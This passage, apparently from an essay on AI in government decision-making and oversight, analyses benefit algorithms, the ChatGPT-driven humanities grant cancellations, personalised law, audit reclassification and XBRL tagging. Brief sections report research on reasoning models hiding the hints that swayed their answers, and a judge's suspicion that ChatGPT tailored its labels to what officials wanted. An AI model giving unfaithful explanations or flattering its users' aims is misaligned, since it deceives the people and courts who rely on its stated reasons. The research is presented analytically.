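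The Court divided the decision into a general part, which the agency publishes, and a personal part, which the claimant can contest. Campbell could therefore tell which fact to contest. Under the same tables, she would have qualified if she had shown that she could do only sedentary work. If a language model read her whole file and returned a judgement, it would combine the two parts, and she could no longer tell which fact to contest.

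The grid made decisions easier but somewhat less accurate, and the dictionary of occupations behind it became outdated. The Department of Labor last revised it in 1991, yet decades later Social Security officials were still refusing claims because, they said, the applicant could work as a nut sorter or a dowel inspector. After newspapers reported this, the Social Security Administration stopped relying on more than a hundred of the listed occupations in 2024. An AI model would have more current information about the labour market, but journalists were able to find the outdated occupations because the agency had to name the ones it relied on.

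### Nurses and tiers in Arkansas

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled people live at home. Until 2016 a nurse visited each person and largely used her own judgement to decide how many hours of care they needed. The state then switched to an algorithm. A nurse still interviewed each person, but the algorithm used some of the answers to place them in one of about two dozen tiers, each with its own allowance of care. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours a week. The algorithm gave her 32, although her condition had not improved, and the nurse couldn't explain why.

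The state had a reasonable argument for the change, since different nurses gave different hours to people with the same needs. But a lawsuit by Legal Aid of Arkansas revealed that a software supplier had left diabetes out of the algorithm and coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. In 2018 a state judge stopped the state from using the system because officials hadn't properly consulted the public before adopting it.

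Each method was open to a different kind of challenge. Dobbs could argue with a nurse and point to things the nurse had missed, but if she won, nobody else would benefit. Unfair differences between nurses' decisions were also hard to detect. She couldn't usefully argue with the algorithm, but her lawyers could recalculate its results, find the coding errors, and get the whole system stopped in one court case, because the state had adopted it as a rule for everyone.

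*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into five kinds by what they make possible for officials and citizens. Arkansas's system was the simplest kind, called hand-coded because people write the rules. Such systems are comparatively easy to trace, but Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a rule refusing a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment may still exclude women on maternity leave.

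With a language model, Dobbs would again be able to argue her case, but her lawyers would have no table of tiers to recalculate. They could argue that a prompt which settles thousands of cases is a rule, and that the state must consult the public about it. That seems right to the extent that the prompt serves the same function as the tiers. But requiring consultation would be awkward in practice, because it takes months and an official can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon.

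David Freeman Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, expects most disputes over government AI to end up in court under existing law, because legislators are unlikely to pass strict new rules for a technology that both causes and corrects errors. He also warns that American administrative law offers only shallow review, and that appeals against individual benefit decisions do little to fix a faulty system. The Arkansas case partly supports his view, since existing law was enough to stop the algorithm, but only through a challenge to the whole system.

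### The humanities grants

The most detailed court record so far of a government using a chatbot to sort cases concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship. In April 2025 more than 1,400 people and organisations learned that it had cancelled their grants, worth over $100 million in total. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this happened.

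The agency's own staff had rated grants "low", "medium", "high" or "N/A" by how closely they were connected with diversity programmes and other subjects the new administration opposed. Two young officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting office, then took over. One of them, Justin Fox, wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "N/A". He pasted the short description of each one into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He told it to begin with yes or no and give an explanation, all in under 120 characters.

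Fox did not define DEI, and admitted that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT classified the restoration of Albany's oldest building as related to DEI because the work would celebrate the architecture of the Dutch colonial period. It gave the same label to a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes. It also gave that label to a project to digitise old radio broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra, because sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity, according to its output.

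The software assessed each description separately, but every decision depended on a single category that was named but never defined. The words "at all" made this worse, because almost anything in the humanities relates to diversity at least slightly. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what the officials wanted and tailored its reasons to that. This is plausible, and an investigator could test it by running the same descriptions again with a proper definition and a neutral question.

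Government lawyers argued that if the humanities grants had been sorted by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. The judge replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", according to Manila Bulletin's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). At least in this court, an agency is still responsible for decisions it delegates to software.

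McMahon held the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They punished grantees for viewpoints the government disliked, which violated the First Amendment. The officials used race, religion, sex and other protected traits to choose which grants to cancel, which violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. And Congress had given power over grants to the head of the Endowment, not to DOGE. The acting head, Michael McDonald, had asked the officials to spare some projects, but conceded in an email that "it's your decision". They refused and sent the notices under his name, and he didn't know that anyone had used ChatGPT.

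The judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. A federal appeals court is now considering the equal protection question, as the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes.

None of the three grounds depends on the use of AI. A precise definition of DEI would not have helped the government, because it would still have been punishing a viewpoint, and the two officials would have had no more authority if they had reviewed the grants without a chatbot. The grantees had also argued that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary. McMahon did not rule on that claim, which comes closest to the question of whether AI can lawfully decide individual cases. A decision-maker with proper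 authority who asked a better model a lawful, well-defined question would be in a much stronger position.

Each grantee in the case received a standard letter, which said that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and didn't mention the project. But a spreadsheet contained an individual reason for every grant that ChatGPT had flagged, and those reasons became some of the best evidence against the government. If officials had crossed out grants by hand, they might have left no explanation.

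But the grantees had to fight to see the spreadsheet. The government first produced 27 documents, which it presented as the complete record of its decision. None mentioned DOGE's criteria or AI. After the judge ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes months of further disputes, in which the grantees alleged that officials had discussed the work on the messaging app Signal and failed to preserve the messages. Three national scholarly associations and the Authors Guild could afford litigation that would be beyond the means of a single claimant who had lost a few hours of home care.

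### The argument for personalised law

So far the law has stayed the same for everybody while AI changed how officials apply it. Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat go further in *Personalized Law* (2021), where they propose that the legal rules themselves should differ from person to person. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People differ in ways that matter to the purpose of a law. A skilled driver creates less danger at 40 miles an hour than a poor one does at 30, and some borrowers need warnings that others would find useless.
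2. A uniform rule has to suit an average person, so it is too strict for some people and too lax for others.
3. The law already accepts this, because judges adjust sentences and damages to the individual. But they do it after the event, and partly by intuition.
4. Data and algorithms can now estimate the relevant differences and tell people in advance what the law requires of them.
5. Treating people differently because of relevant differences is consistent with equality, which requires only that the law treat like people alike.

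Lawmakers could therefore achieve the same goals at less cost by giving each person their own speed limit, drinking age or standard of care. Unlike Casey and Niblett's micro-directives, these commands would vary with the person as well as the situation.

The second premise is hard to dispute. The argument depends most on the fourth, which is strongest where the law has one measurable aim, such as fewer road deaths, and weakest where people disagree about the aim. An algorithm can learn from accident records who drives badly, but there are no comparable records of who deserves more home care.

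An older tradition holds that law has to be general. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of a king called Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. One is to decide each dispute as it comes, without rules, so that his subjects can see no pattern in the results. The economist Friedrich Hayek set a stricter requirement in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). He argued that people are free under laws that are general and fixed beforehand, because the lawmakers could not know whom the laws would affect, so obeying them is different from obeying another person's will.

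Ben-Shahar and Porat can reply that personalised law still has a general rule. Everybody is subject to the same formula, which takes more facts into account than a speed limit does, much as an income tax gives different people different bills. This answers Fuller's complaint about Rex quite well, since Fuller treated the demand that laws be impersonal as a separate matter of fairness. But he also required that people be able to know the rules, that the rules not change constantly, and that officials follow them. These requirements are all hard to meet with a formula that has thousands of inputs and changes every month.

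The reply to Hayek is less convincing. Income tax works as an example because anyone can read the tax bands. If a legislature can tune thousands of weights in a formula and test it on data about real voters, it can find out exactly whom the formula will hurt before adopting it. Hayek allowed laws to distinguish between groups if people inside and outside the group would both accept the distinction as justified. This test makes sense for pensioners or learner drivers, but nobody can apply it to a group that contains only one person.

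Personal rules also make it harder for bystanders to see when somebody is breaking the law. If the limit is 30 for everyone, a pedestrian can see that a car doing 45 is speeding, and can complain if the police stop only some speeding drivers. If limits range from 25 to 50, the pedestrian can't tell whether that car is speeding without looking up the driver's limit. Ben-Shahar and Porat accept that some rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, must stay uniform so that people can coordinate. Letting outsiders check on the police is another good reason for uniformity.

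Their scheme at least has a formula, which experts could examine and a court could reapply. A language model that reads a file and forms an overall judgement is further from Fuller's idea of law, unless the reasons it states can serve as a rule.

### Do a model's reasons explain its answers?

Suppose a caseworker adds a note to Carl's disability file saying that the supervisor expects a refusal. The model refuses the claim and gives three medical reasons. A court would want to know whether the note influenced the refusal.

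Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested something close to this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a statement that a professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. In such cases, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1.

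*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, reports much more reassuring figures from another experiment. The researchers asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place is further south than another, and then the reverse. A model that says yes both times, with a plausible argument each time, must be making up at least one argument to suit its answer. GPT-4o-mini showed this sort of pattern in 13 percent of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length, did so in only 0.04 percent.

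The results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. On ordinary questions, the better models seldom contradicted themselves. When an irrelevant factor influenced them, they usually left it out of their explanations. Courts care most about the second situation. All these models are now old, so an agency would have to repeat the test on its own system and files.

Human officials also decide by instinct and write up respectable reasons later. Courts sometimes reject such a reason as a pretext, as the Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). McMahon cites that case for the principle that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions". More often, courts accept the stated reason and hold the agency to it. If an agency refuses Carl because he works part-time, he can cite the next part-time worker it approves as a comparator.

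A stated reason can therefore be useful even if it wasn't the real cause of the decision, as long as it is general enough to apply to somebody else. A model can easily write reasons that are not general enough. If 100,000 people are each told that all the circumstances of their particular case were weighed, the agency has committed itself to nothing. To keep the benefit of reasons, an agency should require the model to give a reason that would decide other cases too, and then check whether those cases are decided that way. That would bring back something like categories, but officials could develop them from actual cases, as judges do with precedents.

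### Do officials overrule the machine?

Governments often promise that a human will make the final decision. In the grants case, Fox described ChatGPT's answers as only an "intermediary step". McMahon noted that neither Fox nor the government could point to one grant that Fox had let continue because he read ChatGPT's explanation and disagreed with it.

Fox was looking for grants to cancel, so he is not typical. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more inclined to follow advice from either source when it matched ethnic stereotypes. The civil servants did not do this, perhaps because they had just seen what biased algorithms could do in a scandal over childcare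 benefits.

That is moderately good news, but it doesn't show that officials catch bad advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. In a European Commission experiment, also published in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system's advice as a fair one's. These were hiring and lending decisions, not welfare claims, but the reviewer's position is similar, and a reviewer who sees one case at a time can't detect a bias that appears only across many cases.

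Careful review is also expensive. In the invented disability agency, having an official read each file closely enough to disagree with the model would cost about £200 a case, compared with £2 for the model alone. If the official spends only two minutes on each file, the agency keeps most of the saving but gets very little review. As a compromise, officials could decide a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answers, and the agency could then compare the results. A sample of 1,000 cases would cost £200,000, or £2 for each of the agency's 100,000 claims.

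Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) that when nobody can be held responsible for an AI decision, the cause is how people designed the system and the office around it. They would require clear lines of responsibility between humans, and would require agencies to ensure that staff can verify whether the AI is working correctly. The blind sample would help staff verify this better than a signature on every decision would.

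Schmitz and Bryson also see a benefit in human officials' differences in temperament and conscience, because some officials question instructions or report wrongdoing. Better software won't automatically supply this benefit. An office that replaces its officials with one model may treat people more consistently, which is what Arkansas wanted from its algorithm, but it will also apply an unlawful instruction more consistently.

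### Explanation rights in Europe

European law generally gives individuals stronger rights to an explanation than American law does. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, people can, with some exceptions, object to important decisions that a machine makes alone, and can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about how much information that meant.

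A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check suggested that she couldn't afford it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the credit company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to a court or regulator, which would decide what she could see.

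An agency that uses a language model could produce this kind of explanation by changing the file and running the model again. It would need to run each version many times, because the model's answers vary. Suppose the model refuses Carl's claim in 80 runs out of 100, but in 30 out of 100 after someone replaces his doctor's short letter with a longer one that contains the same medical facts. Carl would learn that he was probably refused because of the letter's style, which is far more useful than a fluent paragraph about his health. The right covers only his own data, so he still wouldn't learn how the agency treated Ana and couldn't compare his case with hers.

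The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. Under Article 86, a person harmed by a decision that relied on certain high-risk systems, including many used for welfare, jobs and credit, can ask the organisation to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right was due to start on 2 August 2026, but European lawmakers have since agreed to postpone the main rules on these systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which was also postponed, so it will probably be of little use until December 2027.

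Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to fully automate a decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A German office could therefore automate something like the American disability grid, but it couldn't use a model alone to make a decision that requires weighing all of a person's circumstances.

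## Can overseers use AI to sort the records afterwards?

Carl can't see Ana's file, but an auditor with both files could compare them, and an auditor with all 100,000 could find everybody in Carl's position. Until recently, no audit office could afford the staff to read that many files. With the language models that let an agency drop its categories, an overseer can now check the agency's decisions through reclassification, which means sorting free-form records into categories after the decisions are made.

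One advantage of using AI to sort the records afterwards is that each overseer can choose their own categories, rather than mostly having to use the boxes on the organisation's forms. A charity might sort the agency's files by illness, an auditor by the size of the award, and a journalist by whether the applicant had a lawyer. Overseers can also apply a category they thought of this year to decisions from five years ago.

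### Five steps

An auditor who suspects that the agency's model ignores medical evidence first has to obtain the files, either all of them or a random sample that the agency didn't choose.

The second step is to define the category precisely enough for two strangers to apply it in the same way. "Unfair decision" is too vague; "a decision that contradicts a doctor's finding without giving a reason" is better. A writer for XBRL International, the body responsible for a standard for labelling figures in company accounts, repeatedly asked an AI system the same question about companies whose revenue had increased and got five different answers. The official list of accounting terms contains several kinds of revenue, and because no definition was given, the model guessed which one to use.

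Third, a language model reads every file and labels the decision proper or improper. Fourth, people read and label a random sample of the files, preferably without seeing what the model wrote, because a plausible explanation can lead even an expert to accept a wrong label. Finally, the auditor uses the sample to estimate how often the model was wrong and corrects the total.

The last two steps are easy to skip, since by then the auditor already has a label for every file.

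### Why most of the flags are wrong

Say that 2 percent of the agency's 100,000 decisions are improper, and that the model labels 95 percent of both proper and improper decisions correctly. It flags 1,900 of the 2,000 improper decisions. It also flags 5 percent of the 98,000 proper ones, which is another 4,900. The share of flags that are correct is:

1,900 / (1,900 + 4,900) ≈ 28%

Although the model is 95 percent accurate, most of its flags are wrong, because there are 49 proper decisions for every improper one. A newspaper that reported all 6,800 flagged decisions as improper would give a figure more than three times the true number.

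Now suppose that people read 500 of the flagged files and 1,000 of the others, and find 140 improper decisions in the first sample and one in the second. The auditor can scale each sample up to the group it came from:

Flagged: 6,800 × 140 / 500 = 1,904

Not flagged: 93,200 × 1 / 1,000 ≈ 93

The corrected total is 1,997. With samples of this size, the estimate will usually be within about 330 of the true number. An auditor who read 1,500 random files without a model would usually be within about 710, and would need to read about 7,000 to get within 330. So the model is very useful even though most of its flags are wrong.

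This check costs £500,000, or £5 a case, if it costs £200 for a person to read a file and £2 for the model to read one. In the earlier cost example, AI was worth using overall as long as it added less than £33 a case to overseers' costs. On these figures, up to six overseers could each ask one such question within that limit.

The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify the people affected. To find them, somebody would have to read all 6,800 flagged files, at a cost of £1.36 million, and would still miss the hundred improper decisions the model didn't flag.

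### Turning job descriptions into occupations

Real labelling tasks can be much harder than this. At a firm without job titles, an overseer would have to read what each person does and decide which standard occupation it matches. Health researchers already do this by hand, to find out which workers were exposed to dust or solvents. A trained coder classifies about 2,700 job descriptions a month.

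Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a faster method on 36,062 real job descriptions from a health study. Software searched the official index for likely occupations, and a language model chose among them five times. The most frequent choice became the final answer. At the most detailed level, which has 390 occupations, this answer matched the human coder's choice 42.6 percent of the time, compared with 17.7 to 26 percent for three older tools. At the broadest level, which has ten groups, it matched 70.7 percent of the time.

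Pairs of human coding centres had agreed with each other on only 51 to 56 percent of these descriptions, so a score of 42.6 percent is less poor than it sounds. Job descriptions of this kind are often two to four words long, and several codes may be defensible. This is a problem for the fourth step as well as the third, because hand-checking can correct a model's errors only to the extent that the checkers agree on the right answer. Job adverts contain more information, and *Standard Occupation Classifier* (Rony and Patman, 2025) reports scores of up to 61 percent on them at a similar level of detail.

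A wrong code often does no harm. The health researchers wanted the codes so they could look up who had been exposed to dangerous substances. For twelve kinds of exposure, the model's codes gave the same yes-or-no answer as the human codes in 89.9 to 98.6 percent of cases. Agreement was high partly because many people were not exposed to a given substance. The model's codes missed more than a quarter of the people whom the human codes marked as exposed to aromatic solvents. Even so, an overseer will often do better with a few broad classes than with 390 narrow ones.

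Outsiders already use such codes to study matters that employers don't report. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis*, a 2025 study of American online résumés, used a language model to assign occupation codes to job records so that researchers could compare job changes by gender and race. Models sometimes produced codes that don't exist, so the researchers added a step to replace them with valid ones.

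### Errors that differ between groups

The model's accuracy in the occupation experiment varied widely between occupations, which the average does not show. It correctly classified 84.4 percent of people in the armed forces, but only 13.6 percent of managers and senior officials and 2.3 percent of bookkeepers. It labelled more than half of the bookkeepers as accounting clerks and a fifth as accountants.

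A pay inspector who used this system could miss a pay gap. If the men at a firm described their bookkeeping more grandly than the women did, the model might label the men accountants and the women clerks, and the inspector would not compare their pay.

Errors can also make a disparity appear where none exists. Each row of this table describes 50,000 of the disability agency's decisions, with invented error rates.

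| Applicants | Improper decisions | Improper and flagged | Proper but flagged | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ordinary files | 1,000 | 950 | 2,450 | 3,400 |
| With translated letters | 1,000 | 950 | 3,920 | 4,870 |
| With very short files | 1,500 | 1,200 | about 2,200 | about 3,400 |

The agency treats people with translated letters no worse than people with ordinary files. But the model makes more mistakes on translations, wrongly flagging 8 percent of proper decisions instead of 5 percent, so the agency appears to treat these people 43 percent worse. People with short files do receive 50 percent more improper decisions than people with ordinary files. But a short file contains less for the model to flag, and the model catches only 80 percent of the improper decisions, so the agency appears to treat both groups the same.

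An auditor can't detect this from one hand-checked sample for the whole agency. They have to check a separate sample within each group, which roughly doubles the reading for two groups. They also have to know who belongs to which group, which the applicants suing Workday have found hard to establish.

### Picking the model that gives the right answer

An overseer also has to choose a model and word its instructions, and these choices can determine the finding. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels and used these to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They then compared each conclusion with the one human labels supported.

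Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, more often by missing a real difference than by finding a false one. Wording the instructions carefully hardly helped. The best predictor of a wrong conclusion was how close the result was to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a large disparity is much safer to report than a marginal one.

By choosing among these models and a few rewordings, a researcher who wanted a particular answer could produce a "significant" difference for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where none existed, hide 98.1 percent of the real differences, or reverse the direction of 68.3 percent of them. An agency and its critics could therefore each hire an expert, hand over the same files and receive opposite reports. Readers of either report could not tell that the expert had tried thirty combinations of model and wording first.

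The models in this experiment are now old, and better ones should make fewer mistakes. But the choice of model still matters, because recent models from different companies often disagree even when they apply the same written rule.

With just 100 human labels and no model labels, Baumann and colleagues got false positives about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent when they mixed human and model labels without any correction. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the normal level, but in some cases the share of real differences that went unnoticed rose by as much as 60 percentage points. This task is harder than the disability example, where the auditor wanted only one total and had 1,500 hand-checked files. A regulator about to accuse a company should probably use the correction and accept the missed cases, while one deciding where to send inspectors might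 prefer some false alarms.

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to a model and instructions beforehand, and report every combination they try. An overseer could do the same by depositing the definition, the model's name and the exact instructions with a court before labelling any files.

### Do company accounts still need tags?

Company accounts let us directly compare categories that a firm supplies with categories that a reader works out later. Since 2009, American rules have required public companies to attach standard digital labels to figures in their financial statements, in a format called XBRL. Software can then find net income by its label, without having to interpret the page.

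Accounting professor Ariel Markelevich and three colleagues gave a language model 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023 and asked it for 26 measures, such as total assets. They supplied the reports as plain text, web pages (HTML) or tagged data. The table combines error rates from a summary by Markelevich (2025) with the overall rates from a news report by Lugo, *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*.

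| Format | All errors | Errors in main statements | Errors in notes | Errors of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 18.24% | 16.99% | 29.19% | 8.16% |
| HTML | 15.75% | 14.70% | 28.45% | 5.81% |
| XBRL | 9.19% | 9.46% | 7.37% | 0.11% |

Tags reduced error by 6.56 percentage points compared with HTML, and 5.7 of those points were errors of scale, such as reading thousands as millions. So most of the advantage came from preventing one basic mistake, which better models ought to stop making. That may take time, since Markelevich told Lugo that a newer version of Google's Gemini made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML.

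The other errors are more worrying for an overseer. The model usually took a real figure from the wrong line rather than inventing one, which makes the error harder to notice. It also made more mistakes with large and complicated companies, where mistakes matter most.

In a smaller test, Tesseract Academy found a much narrower gap, with 88.9 percent of answers correct from tags, 86.7 percent from PDF text and 80 percent from HTML. Each format had only 45 runs, so the difference between tags and PDF text is one answer.

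Some companies would like to stop paying for tagging. Lugo reports, in *As AI Advances, XBRL Faces Fresh Questions Over Cost and Value*, that advisers to the board that sets American accounting standards met in March 2026 and discussed whether AI had made tags obsolete. Joe Holmes, the chief accounting officer of Thermo Fisher Scientific, thought it eventually would. Yin Luo of Wolfe Research said investors wanted to keep tags and have every company apply them the same way. The board's chairman, Richard Jones, said a large investment firm had demonstrated a tool that collects financial data without tags. XBRL International (2025) reports that some Members of the European Parliament have asked whether AI could replace digital reporting. It argues that AI can't, because different models give different answers from the same data, but it exists to promote tagging and so has an interest in that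 conclusion.

Companies apply tags inconsistently and add private ones, so the tagged value can differ from the figure in the filing, as *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (2026) points out. But AI models also have trouble with tagging. *FinTagging* (2025) reports that they extract numbers well, but that their performance drops sharply when they have to match each number to the full official list of accounting concepts without special help.

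AI clearly helps where records have no usable tags. Many Indian companies still file scanned images of paper. In *AI Makes the World More Legible*, Bhuvan describes how colleagues at an investment research platform downloaded every filing by every listed company in India and extracted clean text from them. Another team is doing the same for Indian state budgets, which get far less attention than the national budget.

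Where tags exist, dropping them would be a mistake even if models could interpret records without error. A company that tags a figure as revenue has stated that it is revenue, and a regulator can hold the company to that. If the regulator's model supplies the label instead, the company can reply that the regulator misunderstood.

### Checking every transaction

Auditors have gone furthest in checking every record instead of a sample. An auditor who once tested 60 invoices can now use software to check every sale a company made in a year. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of public companies. In research described in the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), the PCAOB found that auditors were applying such analysis to entire accounts, mostly to decide where the risks were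 and increasingly as evidence in itself.

Checking every entry with software removes the risk of an unlucky sample, but the auditor still has to investigate the entries it flags. If it flags half a percent of a million entries, that means 5,000 investigations. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Rules for Auditors on Technology-Aided Analysis* reports that Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said inspectors had found auditors who broke the rules on evaluating flagged items or on checking whether the company's data were reliable. In 2024 the PCAOB clarified that auditors must determine whether flagged items, alone or together, indicate a misstatement or a weakness in the company's controls.

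It is hard to find out whether full-population testing makes audits better. In 2024, Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) asked the six largest audit firms how they managed their automated tools. Some of these tools use machine learning to pick out unusual entries from all of a company's journals or revenue. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) reports that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. They mainly counted how many teams used a tool, typically for licensing purposes. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) reports that KPMG's head of audit quality in Britain called AI's effect on quality "a subjective matter".

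Two years later, some firms were using generative AI to carry out audit procedures. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* still lists impairment as the most common problem. Impairment means that an asset, such as a factory, has lost value, and judging it depends on forecasts of future sales. Inspectors found faults in 49 percent of the audits where they examined it, against 47 percent a year earlier. Reading every past invoice doesn't help much, because the auditor has to challenge the managers' assumptions about the future. Findings on revenue, where firms have used data analysis for years, rose from 19 to 24 percent, while findings on inventory fell from 48 to 26 percent. The numbers of audits are small and the regulator concentrates on risky areas, so we can't infer much about the software from either change.

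American results look better. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that the share of EY audits with serious deficiencies fell to 5 percent in the 2025 inspections, which EY called a "direct result" of investing $1 billion in technology and talent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the improvement across the four largest firms at one in 14,000. Better auditing could explain it, but so could a change in how the PCAOB inspects or how strict it wants to be. Hood (2026), in *PCAOB's Logothetis*, reports that PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis expects AI to strengthen accounting but to do only part of an auditor's job.

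Auditors also have an advantage that other overseers lack, because a company's ledger already sorts every transaction into accounts under rules the company didn't write. Full-population audit is therefore good evidence of what AI can do with well-categorised records, but weaker evidence of what it can do with a folder of letters and chat logs.

### What accurate labels can't fix

Overseers can reclassify records only if they can get them. Anybody can read a price list, but the scholars whose grants the government cancelled needed a judge's order to see most of the documents. If the agency picks which files to hand over, no statistical correction will help, because the hand-checked sample represents only those files. Even a cooperative organisation may not be able to produce the records it holds. The FRC notes that old, disconnected computer systems at some companies prevent auditors from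 using newer tools. And some organisations will cooperate less once they realise how much an outsider can now learn from a large set of documents. Bhuvan expects officials to respond by publishing less.

Privacy is a good reason to keep some records closed. A table showing how many people are in each benefit class reveals little about any of them, but Ana's full file contains her medical history and perhaps her family troubles. If five overseers each want to sort the files differently, there may be five copies that could leak. The agency could run the overseer's model on its own computers and release only the counts. That would protect most applicants, but strangers would still have to read 1,500 files in full to check the labels, and the agency would control the computers used to check its work.

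Some facts were never recorded. Everyone who fills in a form sees the same questions, so even a blank or a "no" is informative. If Ben describes his situation in his own words and doesn't mention living alone, he may live with his sister, or he may not have thought it relevant. An overseer who later wants to compare people who live alone can't tell whether to include him, and a model that always returns a label may give him one without evidence. In other cases the facts were recorded, but nobody can tell which records belong to the same decision.

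Organisations will also learn to write records that suit the overseer's model. In 2000 an American rule stopped companies from giving important news to favoured investors first. Companies have since heavily scripted their disclosures, as Bhuvan observes. With AI, scripting takes almost no effort. Suppose the disability agency learns that the auditor flags decisions which contradict a doctor without giving a reason. It can tell its own model to add a reason every time, and the auditor will stop counting those decisions as improper even though the agency treats nobody differently. The auditor could keep its definition of an improper decision secret until the agency had finalised its records for the year, but then officials wouldn't know what standard they had to meet.

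The agency and its auditor may also use the same model. If the agency's model gives too little weight to short medical letters, the auditor's copy is likely to classify the resulting refusals as proper. Suppose it catches 40 percent of the 2,000 improper decisions instead of 95 percent, and wrongly flags as many proper ones as before. It then catches 800 improper decisions and misses 1,200. A model from another company would probably catch more, though models trained on similar text may make some of the same mistakes.

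Hand-checking can still expose the problem, provided the checkers haven't read the model's reasoning first. A sample of 1,000 unflagged files would now contain about 13 improper decisions, compared with one in the earlier sample. But an auditor short of money would be most tempted to drop the sample of unflagged files, because in a normal year staff read a thousand of them and find almost nothing.

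## What new legal duties could keep such organisations answerable?

Unless the law requires otherwise, auditors can drop a tedious check, and an agency can run a model for years without finding out how often it is wrong. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) makes the fullest proposal for changing this. It concerns American federal agencies, which by April 2026 had reported 3,611 uses of AI to the White House budget office, 445 of them "high-impact".

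### Why agencies became hard to check

Governments hire experts because railways, drugs and air pollution are complicated, but courts, legislators and voters then struggle to follow what the experts do. When the Supreme Court was considering a technical case about emissions, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Whatever makes an agency better at its job tends to make it harder to oversee, a problem Caputo calls the capability-accountability trap. Since 1887 American law has managed this problem with three tools. It settles which body has the power to decide, makes agencies give reasons on a written record, and forces disclosure, as with the uniform railway accounts. The written record lets a judge check whether an agency answered the objections to a pollution limit, even if the judge can't tell whether the limit is right.

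Each tool added steps, and hardly anybody removed any. The latest revision of the federal limit on fine airborne particles changed one number. It took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble, although the statute asks for a "concise general statement". These procedures began as a way for outsiders to check agencies, but eventually only specialists could follow them.

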